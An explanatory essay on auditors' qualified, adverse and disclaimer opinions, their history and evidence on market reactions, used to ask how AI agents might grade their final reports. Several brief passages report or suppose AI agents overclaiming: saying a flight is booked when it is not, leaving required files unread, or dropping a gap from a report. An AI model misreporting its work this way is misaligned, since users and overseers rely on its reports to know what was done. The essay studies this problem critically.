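# Should AI agents qualify their conclusions the way auditors do?

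## What is an audit opinion, and how does the auditor choose one?

An audit opinion is an independent accountant's formal statement on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Auditors sometimes finish without the evidence they wanted, or with evidence that the accounts are wrong. For decades they have had a few fixed forms for reporting this: the qualified opinion, the adverse opinion and the disclaimer of opinion. AI systems that work through long tasks on their own face a similar problem. A system that had 40 files to review and read 31 of them must still tell its user something, and whether it should have to choose from a similarly short list is an open question.

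An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as file access, search or code execution. Its transcript is the full record of those steps, including every tool call and result. Its final report is what it tells the user about what it did and found. Transcripts are long (the equivalent of dozens of pages each in the tests behind the British AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*), so most users will rely on the final report. That report can be wrong about the work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the real test is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the experiments of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread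 in 67.9% of runs.

### Who takes part, and how much evidence is enough

Management prepares the accounts (formally, the financial statements), usually overseen by a board of directors. The auditor, who is independent of the company, examines them and issues an opinion. The readers are shareholders, lenders and anyone else who uses the accounts to make decisions. Ireland's audit regulator, the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority (IAASA), has adopted the international auditing standards almost word for word. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 200 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the purpose of an audit is to raise these readers' confidence in the accounts. The auditor gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers run it well.

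An audit depends on management accepting responsibility for the accounts and the internal controls behind them. Management must also give the auditor all the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to anyone in the company the auditor needs to question.

Before giving an opinion, the auditor needs *sufficient appropriate evidence*, meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. How much is enough depends on how likely a misstatement is and how good the evidence is, so a bank's direct confirmation of a balance may replace a stack of internal printouts. The aim is to reduce audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. IAASA defines the result, reasonable assurance, as a high level of assurance that falls short of certainty, because most audit evidence is "persuasive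 rather than conclusive".

An auditor therefore does not look at everything. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of listed companies in the United States, sets out its rules for departures from a clean opinion in the PCAOB's *AS 3105*. In the model reports there, the auditor tells readers that the work included examining evidence "on a test basis", which in plain terms means by sampling. An auditor who checked 31 invoices out of 40 might quite properly give a clean opinion, the statement that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects, if those 31 were enough to settle the matter. Unexamined items trouble the opinion only when they leave the evidence short. (An agent whose user asked it to read all 40 files is in a different position, since the reading was itself the task.)

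### Material and pervasive

The choice between opinions depends mostly on whether two adjectives apply. *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the UK Financial Reporting Council's version of the international materiality standard, treats a misstatement as *material* if, alone or together with others, it "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users" who rely on the accounts. The auditor considers the needs that readers share as a group, not one shareholder's particular interest, and may assume that readers know something about business and will study the figures with reasonable diligence.

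Auditors often start from a percentage when setting the materiality threshold. The FRC's examples are 5 percent of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1 percent of total revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, with higher or lower figures where the circumstances call for them. An error below the threshold can still be material because of its nature. The auditor sets a lower threshold for items where readers may care about modest amounts, such as directors' pay and dealings with related parties. The auditor also plans the work around a second, smaller figure, *performance materiality*, to leave room for small errors that add up and for errors that nobody has found. An auditor who learns something during the audit that would have led to a different threshold at the start must revise it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international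 standards, plans to start revising its materiality standard in 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan 2024–2027* (2026).

*ISA 705 (Revised)*, the IAASB's international standard on modified opinions, defines *pervasive* without setting a percentage. The effects of a problem are pervasive if, in the auditor's judgement, they spread beyond particular items in the accounts, are confined to one item that makes up or could make up a substantial proportion of the whole, or concern a disclosure that is fundamental to understanding the accounts. A problem with a single item can therefore be pervasive. In a sample report in IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish adoption of the standard, the auditor has no access to the management or auditors of a joint venture that represents over 90% of a group's net assets, and so gives no opinion on the group's accounts.

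The PCAOB treats pervasiveness more loosely, as one factor in judging materiality, alongside the dollar amount, the item's importance to the particular company (inventory matters a great deal to a manufacturer) and the effect on the accounts as a whole. Under either set of rules, two competent auditors could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a problem is pervasive.

### From the problem to the opinion

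When there is a problem, the auditor first has to establish whether the evidence shows that the accounts are wrong or there is too little evidence to tell. The PCAOB forbids a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion, if the auditor believes on the basis of the audit that the accounts depart materially from accounting rules. The auditor must report that the accounts are wrong.

The PCAOB does not treat uncertainty about the future as missing evidence. If a company is defending a lawsuit, for example, nobody can have conclusive evidence of the verdict at the time of the audit. The auditor considers whether the evidence that exists now, or should exist, supports management's account of the lawsuit and what it discloses about it. If it does, a clean opinion is ordinarily right. This changes when relevant evidence exists, or once did, but the auditor could not get it, perhaps because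 the company did not keep its records or management withheld them.

A *scope limitation* is anything that keeps the auditor from the evidence. The IAASB sorts the causes into circumstances beyond the company's control, circumstances related to the nature or timing of the auditor's work, and limits imposed by management. IAASA's examples include a government seizing the records of part of a group indefinitely and a company appointing its auditor too late for the auditor to watch the year-end stock count.

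An auditor who cannot carry out a particular procedure must try to get the same evidence another way. If a different procedure supplies enough of it, there is no scope limitation and the opinion does not change. This step helps reserve qualified opinions for cases where the auditor could not get the evidence.

What remains is a judgement of size. Where the auditor knows of a misstatement, its effect is there to measure. Where evidence is missing there is nothing to measure, so the auditor has to ask how large the effects of any undetected misstatements could be, while allowing that there may be none. If the effect, actual or possible, is not material, the opinion is clean. If it is material, the auditor asks whether it is also pervasive, and the answer fixes the opinion:

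| What the auditor has found | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion can mean either that one part of the accounts is wrong or that the auditor does not know whether it is. Both carry the same heading, so a reader has to check the wording to tell which applies. If the problem is pervasive, the two situations get different names.

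The IAASB also allows for a disclaimer in extremely rare cases involving several uncertainties. The auditor may have enough evidence about each one and still be unable to form an opinion on the financial statements as a whole, because the uncertainties could interact and their effects could accumulate.

### One company, five outcomes

Take a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of 10 million, and an auditor who sets materiality at 5 percent of that, or 500,000.

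Suppose the auditor finds that the company booked 200,000 of profit a few days too early, and management declines to correct it. The error is 2 percent of profit, well below the 500,000 threshold, and nothing in its nature makes it sensitive, so the auditor gives a clean opinion despite knowing about it. If the auditor had found three such errors, all inflating profit, their total of 600,000 would have exceeded the threshold even though each error alone was below it.

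Now suppose that the accounts include 800,000 of stock that the auditor could not count because the appointment came after the year-end. The auditor tries counting the stock later and working back through deliveries and sales, but the warehouse records are too poor. Profit could be overstated by up to 800,000, depending on how much of the stock existed. The auditor judges that the possible effect is material but not pervasive, because it stems from one item of moderate size. The auditor therefore gives a qualified opinion for lack of evidence, stating that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter.

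In another version, the auditor can count the stock but finds that the company has overvalued it by 800,000. The goods are out of date, and the company still values them at cost, although accounting rules require the lower of cost and what they would now sell for. The auditor again gives a qualified opinion, but because the misstatement is known, the wording becomes "except for the effects". The auditor must also give the amounts where practicable. Here, cost of sales should have been 800,000 higher and pre-tax profit should have been 9.2 million, with tax, net income and shareholders' equity correspondingly lower. The sample report on overvalued stock that IAASA reproduces has a blank for each of these figures except pre-tax profit. A reader can use these amounts to correct the accounts, whereas a reader whose auditor could not count the stock knows only that the stock figure may be wrong.

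In a worse case, a server failure destroys most of the company's sales records, and neither backups nor customers can replace them. Sales affect revenue, the debts that customers owe, cash, tax and profit. Any misstatement could be large and affect almost any part of the accounts, so the auditor disclaims an opinion. The auditor isn't accusing the company of anything. The sales figures may be entirely correct, but the auditor has no basis for saying whether they are.

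Finally, suppose the records are all in order but management has left a large subsidiary out of the group's accounts. The auditor knows that most lines of the accounts are wrong and gives an adverse opinion. IAASA's sample adverse report concerns a group that bought a subsidiary during the year and did not consolidate it, because it had yet to work out the fair values of some of the subsidiary's assets and liabilities. Accounting rules required the group to use provisional amounts. The auditor in the sample tells the reader that the size of the effects is unknown. An auditor can give an adverse opinion without knowing the right figures, provided there is enough evidence to be sure that the accounts as a whole are not fair.

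### The rules on wording

Auditors have little freedom in how they phrase these opinions. Under the IAASB's rules, the opinion must carry the heading "Qualified Opinion", "Adverse Opinion" or "Disclaimer of Opinion", and a section headed "Basis for Qualified Opinion" (or the equivalent) must describe the matter behind it. If evidence was missing, the auditor must explain why in that section. The PCAOB requires auditors to give all the substantive reasons for a qualified opinion in one or more separate paragraphs immediately after the opinion, and to refer to those paragraphs in the opinion itself. Someone who reads only the opinion paragraph will therefore learn that there is an exception and where to find it.

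The auditor has to state the exception using the word "except" or "exception". Both the PCAOB and IAASA reject "subject to" and "with the foregoing explanation" as not clear or forceful enough. For example, "fair, subject to the stock figure" leaves a reader unsure whether the auditor objects to the stock figure or merely mentions it. The PCAOB also rules out saying that accounts are fair "when read in conjunction with Note 1", because readers are likely to misunderstand it.

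If an auditor could not see some of the evidence, the exception in the opinion must refer to the possible effects on the accounts, because the reader has to know which figures may be wrong as a result. The PCAOB finds it unacceptable to write that the accounts are fair except for the limitation on the audit's scope, because that wording ties the exception to the restriction on the auditor's work.

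Most of the special rules for disclaimers guard against false comfort. The auditor writes that the firm "was engaged to audit" the accounts, because "has audited" would imply that the audit was finished. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor should not list the procedures performed, because a long list of completed work may overshadow the disclaimer. The auditor also may not add a *piecemeal opinion*, a clean verdict on a few selected items, to a disclaimer or an adverse opinion on the accounts as a whole. IAASA explains that most other commentary is kept out of a disclaimer because it might make the accounts look more credible than they are. But an auditor who disclaims must still report any other problem that would on its own have led to a modified opinion.

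Despite the ban on piecemeal opinions, an auditor who could not verify the figures at the start of the year may disclaim an opinion on the year's profit and cash flows while giving a clean opinion on the financial position at year-end. IAASA considers this consistent with the ban because the auditor has not disclaimed an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

Standard-setters wanted audit reports to be uniform because, according to IAASA, consistency helps readers understand the reports and notice when something unusual has happened. If auditors each described gaps in their own words, readers would find it harder to tell a serious gap from a minor one.

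### When management causes the gap

The rules treat an auditor kept out of a warehouse by the finance director differently from one kept out by a flood, even though both lack the same evidence. Under the IAASB's standard, if management imposes a limit that the auditor thinks is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must first ask management to lift it. If management refuses, the auditor must normally tell the board and look for other ways to get the evidence. If those fail and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion, as they would after a flood. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit if that is practicable and lawful, and may disclaim an opinion only if it is not.

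An auditor cannot always withdraw. Auditors of public bodies, for example, may have a legal duty to finish. An auditor who has nearly completed the work may decide to carry on as far as possible, disclaim an opinion and explain the limitation before withdrawing. IAASA notes that a limit imposed by management may also affect how the auditor assesses the risk of fraud and decides whether to keep the client.

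The PCAOB is stricter. When a client's restrictions significantly limit the scope of the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. If the manufacturer's management had barred the auditor from counting the 800,000 of stock, an auditor under the international rules could still have given a qualified opinion. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor would have had to decide whether the ban significantly limited the audit and, if so, would ordinarily have disclaimed. The stricter rule makes some sense, since a company might otherwise be glad to accept one mild exception in the auditor's opinion to avoid an embarrassing stock count.

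An auditor who expects to issue any kind of modified opinion must first tell the board why and show it the proposed wording. The board can then confirm the facts, dispute them or provide the missing information. Providing that information sometimes makes the modification unnecessary.

### Drawing attention without qualifying

The auditor can add an *emphasis-of-matter paragraph* to direct readers to something that the accounts already deal with correctly and that is fundamental to understanding them. The examples in IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 706 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) include uncertainty over exceptional litigation, a major catastrophe that affects the company's finances and a significant event after the year-end. If the manufacturer's main factory burned down in January and its December accounts described the fire properly, the auditor could give a clean opinion and still direct readers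 to the note about the fire.

An auditor who adds an emphasis of matter paragraph must give it its own heading, refer in it only to information in the accounts, and tell the reader that the opinion is not modified on this point. IAASA cautions that widespread use of these paragraphs may weaken their effect. It also cautions that they cannot replace a modified opinion where the rules require one, or the separate going-concern warning, in which an auditor reports serious doubt that the company will survive the coming year. Without that restriction, an auditor under pressure from a client could give a clean opinion and mention the trouble lower in the report.

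### How sure the auditor set out to be

The four opinions express the auditor's conclusion. The parties settle separately, before the work starts, how thoroughly the auditor will check. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the standard for assurance on subjects other than historical accounts, distinguishes two kinds of engagement. For *reasonable assurance*, the level of a full audit, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion outright. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work and accepts a greater risk. The result must still be meaningful, which the IAASB explains as likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree clearly more than inconsequential.

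The wording of the conclusion depends on the level of assurance. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance writes that the information is fairly presented. A practitioner giving limited assurance writes, as in the model reports of the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" otherwise. In the model report, the practitioner adds that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. The format also includes a summary of the work performed, which readers need because a statement that the practitioner found nothing is informative only if they know where the practitioner looked.

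The level of assurance and the type of conclusion vary independently. The IAASB's sample reports include an adverse conclusion and a disclaimer at the limited level, and one report that gives reasonable assurance on some disclosures and limited assurance on others. A clean conclusion deserves less trust after light work than after a full audit. This distinction will soon matter to more companies, because the new international standard on sustainability assurance covers both levels. It takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to *New resources to support accountants on ISSA 5000* from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales.

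## Where did the categories come from, and why were some dropped?

Auditors in Britain and the United States developed the four opinions gradually over about seventy years, usually after a report had misled someone. They also tried and later abandoned two other forms, the piecemeal opinion and the "subject to" opinion.

Audit reports in nineteenth-century Britain could be long or short, informative or vague, according to O'Reilly's *Accounting History and the Rise of Civilization, Volume II*. In *Auditors* (1918, 11th ed.), a manual for British accountants, Pixley recalls that for many years "Audited" or "Audited and found correct" was enough for a company. A certificate this short implied that the auditor had done everything an audit could involve, whether or not the auditor meant that.

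Auditors with a reservation could word it however they liked. In one of Pixley's specimens, the auditor writes that the company has written nothing off its patents for many years and that he cannot say what they are worth. In another, he has not seen the title deeds, which he is told are with the company's bankers. In a third, the managing director collected money from customers without accounting for it at the time, and the company has since recovered it all. A modern auditor would want to know whether each of these was a misstatement, a scope limitation or neither. Pixley lists them together as possible additions, without indicating how serious each one is.

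When auditors chose their own wording, they could also mislead readers. The auditors of a Manchester cotton company certified that its manager in Egypt was responsible for a £1,306 "deficiency" of stock, although they had heard that the figure was really a fall in the stock's value, for which he was not responsible. He sued the company for libel and lost, because the law protected the circulation of the auditors' report to shareholders.

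### Why a hint was not enough

Victorian bank auditors had a good reason for being vague. Pixley quotes a past president of the chartered accountants' institute, who warned a committee on company law in an 1895 memorandum that a bank's existence depends on its audit as well as its assets, so an auditor takes a very serious step by putting anything in the certificate that might affect the bank's stability. If a doubt in the certificate started a run, the shareholders could lose the business the auditor was trying to protect. Auditors therefore often used wording that revealed nothing to the public but might prompt an alert shareholder to question the directors at the annual meeting.

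The Court of Appeal considered this practice the same year in the case of the London and General Bank. The bank's auditor had told the directors in a detailed confidential report that the security behind its loans was insufficient and would be hard to turn into cash. He told the shareholders only that the value of the assets was "dependent upon realization". The bank paid a dividend it could not afford and then collapsed, and the court held the auditor liable.

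The judge, Nathaniel Lindley, began from the auditor's duty under the Companies Acts to report directly to the shareholders, so that they would have independent information about the company's position. Telling the directors did not satisfy that duty, and neither did the sentence about realisation. Lindley called that sentence a truism, since the value of any loan depends on what the lender can get back. An auditor could have written the same sentence about a sound bank. In Lindley's words, "Information and means of information are by no means equivalent terms". An auditor who says only enough to make some shareholders ask for more leaves them to find out for themselves, and here they would have had to ask the directors who were presenting the doubtful accounts.

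An AI agent does much the same thing when it ends its final report by noting that the results depend on the quality of the data. That caveat would be true of almost any task, so a user could not learn from it that nine of the 40 files failed to open.

Lindley required auditors to take reasonable care, not to guarantee the accounts, so a careful auditor could honestly certify accounts that later proved wrong. Where publicity would hurt the shareholders, an auditor could also make a confidential report to them and tell them where to read it. Parliament made this easier in the Companies (Consolidation) Act of 1908. Directors could keep the auditor's report separate from the published balance sheet, as long as the balance sheet referred to the report, someone read it out at the general meeting and any shareholder could inspect it.

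The 1908 Act also made auditors report whether they had obtained all the information they required, and whether in their opinion the balance sheet gave a "true and correct view" of the company's affairs. These are early versions of the two questions behind today's opinions. An auditor whose answer was "partly" still had to write their own wording.

### A standard report and a fraud

American accountants settled on a common wording for the auditor's report in the early 1930s. *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978), by the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, traces the word "principles" in that wording to correspondence in 1932 between the New York Stock Exchange and the American Institute of Accountants, the profession's national body. Under the agreed wording, auditors gave an opinion that the accounts fairly presented the company's position in accordance with accepted principles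 of accounting.

Readers of the standard report still could not tell how much work the auditors had done. In December 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a large drug wholesaler whose accounts had passed their audits, had invented about a fifth of its assets. The company's president had made up stock in warehouses and debts owed by customers. The auditors had not watched anyone count the stock or asked the customers to confirm what they owed. Ordinary practice at the time did not require either step.

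The Institute's new Committee on Auditing Procedure published its first statement in October 1939 and made both steps a normal part of an audit. This raised the question of whether an auditor could skip a stock count that the client did not want to pay for and still give an opinion. The committee's second statement, in December 1939, dealt with opinions based on a "restricted examination", and the committee returned to the subject twice in 1942. That year it also issued separate guidance on stock counts in wartime, when a factory with military orders might not want to stop production for a count.

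When an audit was incomplete, some auditors left out the opinion. A reader who saw an accounting firm's name on the accounts might then assume that the firm approved of them. In December 1947 the committee issued a statement on reports without an opinion, and it revised the statement in 1949. The resulting rule required auditors either to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole or to state that they could not and explain why.

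The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on Auditing Procedure, no. 25-32* (1962) explain that the rule was meant to keep readers from misjudging how much responsibility the auditor was taking. It applied whenever an auditor's name was associated with a set of accounts. A firm that merely typed up unaudited figures on its own stationery, without comment, had to mark every page as unaudited. Under a similar rule, an AI agent's final report would be at fault if it had no grade, because users may assume that the task succeeded.

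### The categories in 1962, and one that did not last

The last of these statements, from September 1962, set out the clean, qualified and adverse opinions and the disclaimer in nearly their present form. The role of the adverse opinion had grown the most. In 1954 the profession's guidance had said only that "it is possible that cases may occur" in which an auditor concludes that the accounts are not fair. By 1962 an auditor who reached that conclusion had to give an adverse opinion and could not disclaim. Without this rule, an auditor who knew that the accounts were badly wrong could have avoided a quarrel with the client by claiming to have no opinion.

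The American Institute of Accountants also barred auditors who had left out necessary procedures from adding that nothing had come to their attention to suggest that the figures were wrong. Auditors still use that phrase in limited assurance, but after an incomplete audit it would have reassured readers more than the work justified.

But the 1962 rules still allowed piecemeal opinions. These were appealing because the auditor may have thoroughly checked some items, such as cash or property, and the reader would otherwise lose the benefit of that work.

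Auditors had difficulty deciding which items the problem had left untouched. The American Institute of Accountants warned that an auditor who had missed the year-end stock count would ordinarily be wrong to vouch for "all the other accounts". Doubt about the stock carries over into the cost of sales, and from there into gross profit, tax, net profit and retained earnings. Vouching for a single item might also take more work than checking it as part of a whole audit. The profession ended the practice in 1974 because a list of approved items could easily overshadow the disclaimer above it.

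An agent's work is often easier to separate into independent parts than a set of accounts. If an agent was asked to summarise 40 unrelated contracts and could open only 31, its 31 summaries may still be good. If it was asked for the total liability under all 40, the missing nine affect the answer, and listing the contracts it did read would not correct the total.

### What "subject to" was for

The "subject to" opinion was the other form to disappear. In 1962 the American Institute of Accountants recommended "except for" in qualified opinions generally but allowed "subject to" when the outcome of a matter was uncertain. In its main example, a company is disputing its tax bill, the courts have given conflicting decisions, and nobody can yet work out what the company owes. The auditor writes that the accounts are fair subject to any adjustments that may follow from the final ruling. The phrase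 could also cover doubts about management's judgement, such as whether a research project would succeed and earn back its costs.

Auditors could not use it when a client had restricted their work. If the uncertain sum was very large compared with the company's net assets, the auditor might have to disclaim an opinion rather than qualify it.

The flooring manufacturer Armstrong Cork received a typical "subject to" opinion on its 1974 accounts. A rival had sued it for infringing patents on a process for embossing vinyl, and in February 1975 an appeal court upheld a ruling against it, but the damages were still unknown. The auditors, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., found the accounts fair "subject to the effect", if any, of the outcome, and referred readers to a note about the case. Management said there that it believed the liability could have no material adverse effect on the company. Yet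 the rules called for a qualification only when an uncertainty was material. A shareholder who read both the opinion and the note could not tell whether the auditors disagreed with management or were just pointing to the note.

### The case against it and the case for it

The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities used the Armstrong Cork report as an example in its 1978 report, which recommended abolishing the "subject to" opinion. The profession had set up the commission as an independent body in 1974, and it is usually called the Cohen Commission after its chairman, Manuel Cohen.

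One of its objections was that the form put two opposite situations under one heading. An auditor who qualified an opinion only because of an uncertainty was supposed to agree with everything management had reported, while any other qualification meant that the auditor had disagreed with management about the accounts or had been unable to do part of the work. Readers might even expect the company to correct its accounts once the lawsuit ended, although new accounting rules had almost eliminated such restatements.

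The form also required auditors to forecast outcomes. A huge claim with almost no chance of success did not call for a qualification, so the auditor had to judge how likely the company was to lose. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities saw no reason to think auditors could predict a verdict, the sales of a new product or the passage of a tax bill any better than a well-informed reader. Auditors did have an advantage in a few areas, such as disputes over tax regulations. If they thought management had misjudged such a matter, they should ask for a correction and, if management refused, give an "except for" or adverse opinion.

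The Commission's remaining objection was that readers who knew auditors used "subject to" opinions to flag some uncertainties might conclude that a company with a clean opinion faced none. But every company faces risks that no auditor can list. The Commission's example was the drinks industry, which suffered badly when the authorities banned cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners. Any warning system makes unflagged cases look safer than they are to some extent, and the problem is worse when nobody can say exactly what triggers a warning.

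Auditors' main argument for keeping the "subject to" opinion was legal protection. When a company fails, its auditor may be the only party left with money, and some auditors believed that such an opinion would help them in court. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities found little support for this. In *Herzfeld*, a case over a doubtful debt from a property deal, a "subject to" opinion had not protected the auditors. The court held that investors were entitled to decide for themselves "on the basis of the stark facts". In two cases about restricted audits, one auditor won and the other lost, depending on whether the report had adequately disclosed the restriction.

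A better argument for keeping the "subject to" qualification is that it helped readers. It appeared in the opinion itself, where a hurried lender would see it, and someone independent of the company decided whether to include it. The Commission wanted to replace it with a fuller note on uncertainties. Management writes the notes, and the managers of a troubled company have every reason to understate the uncertainties. The auditor would check that the note was adequate, but a reader is more likely to miss a note on page 40 than two words in the opinion.

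The Commission does not seem to have answered this point. It showed that the phrase was ambiguous, which is a reason to make the warning clearer but not necessarily to remove it from the opinion.

### What replaced it

The American profession took ten years to act. In 1988 it abolished the "subject to" opinion and told auditors to describe a material uncertainty in a separate paragraph after a clean opinion. That year it also required them to consider in every audit whether to give a going-concern warning. In the mid-1990s the paragraph on other uncertainties became optional, but the going-concern warning stayed compulsory.

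Australia made a similar change in 1996, replacing the "subject to" opinion with the emphasis-of-matter paragraph. Carson, Ferguson and Simnett (2006), in *Australian Audit Reports*, describe this as part of an international effort to stop auditors "sitting on the fence". Auditors now had to decide whether management had disclosed the uncertainty properly. If it had, they gave a clean opinion and could point readers to the disclosure. If it had not, they had to qualify the opinion.

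Carson and colleagues classified the audit reports of about 90 percent of Australian listed companies from 1996 to 2003. Auditors had qualified between 15 and 20 percent of reports in the 1980s. The rate was 8.49 percent in 1996, when the rules changed, and below 4 percent in every year after that. They conclude that the new rules had the desired effect of encouraging better disclosure in place of qualified opinions.

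Their figures also fit a less flattering explanation, because auditors seem to have gone on flagging about as many companies as before under a milder label. In 1996, auditors gave "subject to" opinions to 5.59 percent of companies and clean opinions with an emphasis of matter to another 4.50 percent, or about 10 percent altogether. From 1997 to 2000, between 8.39 and 10.88 percent received a clean opinion with an emphasis of matter, nearly always because of an uncertainty. The longer fall in qualifications since the 1980s has other causes too. Many of the earlier qualifications concerned breaches of accounting standards, and a law requiring companies to follow those standards had since removed one common reason to qualify.

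### Close to pass or fail

The end of "subject to" left companies listed in the United States with almost no middle grade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, generally does not accept accounts with an opinion qualified over accounting principles or the scope of the audit. The policy on accounting principles dates from 1938, when the SEC announced that it would presume accounts misleading if they relied on principles without substantial authoritative support, even if the auditor's certificate or a footnote disclosed the problem. A company whose auditor writes "except for" has therefore not met its duty to file audited accounts. Adverse opinions and disclaimers do not meet it either.

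The SEC accepted "subject to" opinions on uncertainties, so a listed company could publish a qualified report until 1988. Since then, its report has had to be clean, though it may include a going-concern warning or another added paragraph. American rules still include qualified and adverse opinions, but a listed company that receives one has to fix the problem and file again.

This policy gives the auditor leverage over management. Management cannot keep an improper figure by accepting a qualified opinion, so it usually has to correct the figure or produce the missing evidence before it files. The scarcity of qualified opinions among listed companies is therefore poor evidence that auditors and managers rarely disagree. But shareholders lose information, because a company that gave way on five points the night before filing gets the same opinion as one whose accounts were right from the start.

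A user could impose the same policy on an AI agent by rejecting any final report with a qualification. The agent might then go back and read the files it missed, but it might instead leave the gap out of its report, and the user would have no independent auditor to notice the omission.

### More detail under the same opinion

After the financial crisis of 2008, investors and regulators complained that a bank could collapse within months of receiving the same standard report as other companies. Regulators responded by asking auditors for more detail without adding any grades. The UK's Financial Reporting Council moved first. From 2013, it required auditors of many listed companies to describe the risks of misstatement that had most affected their work, state the materiality threshold they had used, and explain what the audit had covered.

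The international standard-setter followed in 2015 with *key audit matters*, the matters the auditor judges most significant in the audit. The PCAOB adopted its own version, *critical audit matters*, in 2017, and the largest American companies began to include them in 2019. A matter is critical if the auditor discussed it, or was required to discuss it, with the company's audit committee, if it relates to material items, and if it called for especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. The auditor must explain why each one was difficult and how the audit dealt with it.

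Suppose a company has bought a competitor and values the goodwill from the purchase at 300 million, a figure that depends on forecasts of sales ten years ahead. Under the old standard report, a satisfied auditor would have given a clean opinion without mentioning the goodwill. The auditor now still gives a clean opinion, but also identifies the valuation as a critical matter and describes the work on it, such as comparing earlier forecasts with actual sales and bringing in a valuation specialist.

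Researchers disagree about how much investors use these passages, but they avoid some faults of the older forms. A passage about goodwill does not suggest that the figure is wrong, as "subject to" might have done. Under the international standard, the auditor must explain that the report gives no separate opinion on any key audit matter, which keeps the passages from becoming piecemeal opinions. An auditor cannot use them in place of a qualification, just as with an emphasis of matter. Where its rules on critical audit matters apply, the PCAOB requires them in qualified reports too, so a reader can learn what was wrong with one figure and what was hard to judge about the others.

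## What do readers take from a qualified opinion?

Readers usually get a qualified opinion alongside bad news about the company, which makes the effect of the auditor's words hard to measure. Suppose a company reports a heavy loss, discloses that its bank may call in a loan, and publishes its auditor's going-concern warning, all on the same morning. Its shares fall by 20 percent. Some shareholders may have sold because of the warning, but the loss and the loan were reason enough to sell, and nobody can tell from the price how many sellers had read the audit report.

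Statisticians call this problem confounding, and it can also hide an effect. If investors saw the trouble coming and sold months ago, the shares will hardly move when the auditor confirms it. Shevlin and Whittred (1984), in *Audit Qualifications and Share Prices*, found no substantive evidence that qualified reports moved share prices in the month they were announced. But shareholders in companies that received certain types of qualification had already earned unusually poor returns over the previous twelve months.

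Myers, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications*, explain why investors' reaction to a going-concern warning can't be measured simply by comparing companies that received one with similar companies that did not. When they matched companies on profitability, debt and measures of distress, about 9.0 percent of those with a warning went bankrupt, against about 0.5 percent of those without one. The matching had missed much of the trouble, which might include a breached loan contract or a problem with a regulator. Investors may have known about that trouble, so a sharper fall in the shares of companies with warnings may have nothing to do with the audit report.

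Researchers have also studied some types of opinion far more than others. Because the SEC generally does not accept accounts with a qualified opinion, most American work concerns clean opinions with a going-concern warning or another added paragraph. Researchers often call these reports "modified", a term they also use for qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers. Evidence on qualified opinions in the strict sense comes mainly from the "subject to" era, from China and from experiments. Few researchers question readers directly. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021) reviewed 172 recent papers on going-concern reporting, of which 153 used archives such as share prices and company filings, 12 used experiments and 6 used surveys.

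### What happens to share prices

In *When Auditors Say 'No,' Does the Market Listen?*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) review the literature and report that the first American studies of audit qualifications, in the early 1980s, found no systematic response in share prices. One difficulty, they explain, was that researchers did not know which day's prices to examine, because an opinion could reach investors through several channels.

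Dopuch, Holthausen and Leftwich (1986), in *Abnormal stock returns associated with media disclosures*, found a statistically significant fall in share prices when the *Wall Street Journal* announced that a company had received a "subject to" opinion. The result is odd because the newspaper was repeating information that was already public. Investors may have overlooked the opinion until the newspaper reported it. But Letourneau, in *Evidence on whether media disclosure of "subject to" audit opinions*, tested more recent data and concluded that the reaction does not exist, so the original finding is a weak basis for any theory about how people read these opinions.

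Fields and Wilkins (1991), in *The information content of withdrawn audit qualifications*, studied 52 withdrawals of "subject to" opinions announced between 1978 and 1987. They chose cases with no other news that might have affected the share price, and found that returns rose. The rise may partly reflect shareholders' reaction to the end of the lawsuit or tax dispute behind the opinion, since that would often be why the auditor withdrew the qualification.

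Going-concern warnings at first seemed to have a stronger effect. *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (Menon and Williams, 2010) used a much larger sample than earlier studies and found that shares did worse than expected when companies disclosed the warning. The effect grew with the proportion of shares held by institutions such as pension funds, and was not detectable where they held few. Institutions also reduced their holdings after the warning. Menon and Williams conclude that sophisticated investors drive the response, because these investors know how much finance the company needs and what its loan contracts say.

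Myers and colleagues then showed how much of such a response could come from other announcements. Most companies in their sample disclosed a new warning alongside their annual earnings announcements, which were full of other bad news. To separate the two, the researchers compared companies that published the warning with their earnings to companies that announced earnings first and published the audit report containing the warning later. If investors cared about the warning in its own right, the second group's shares should have fallen less than the first group's on the day of the earnings, then fallen again when the audit report came out.

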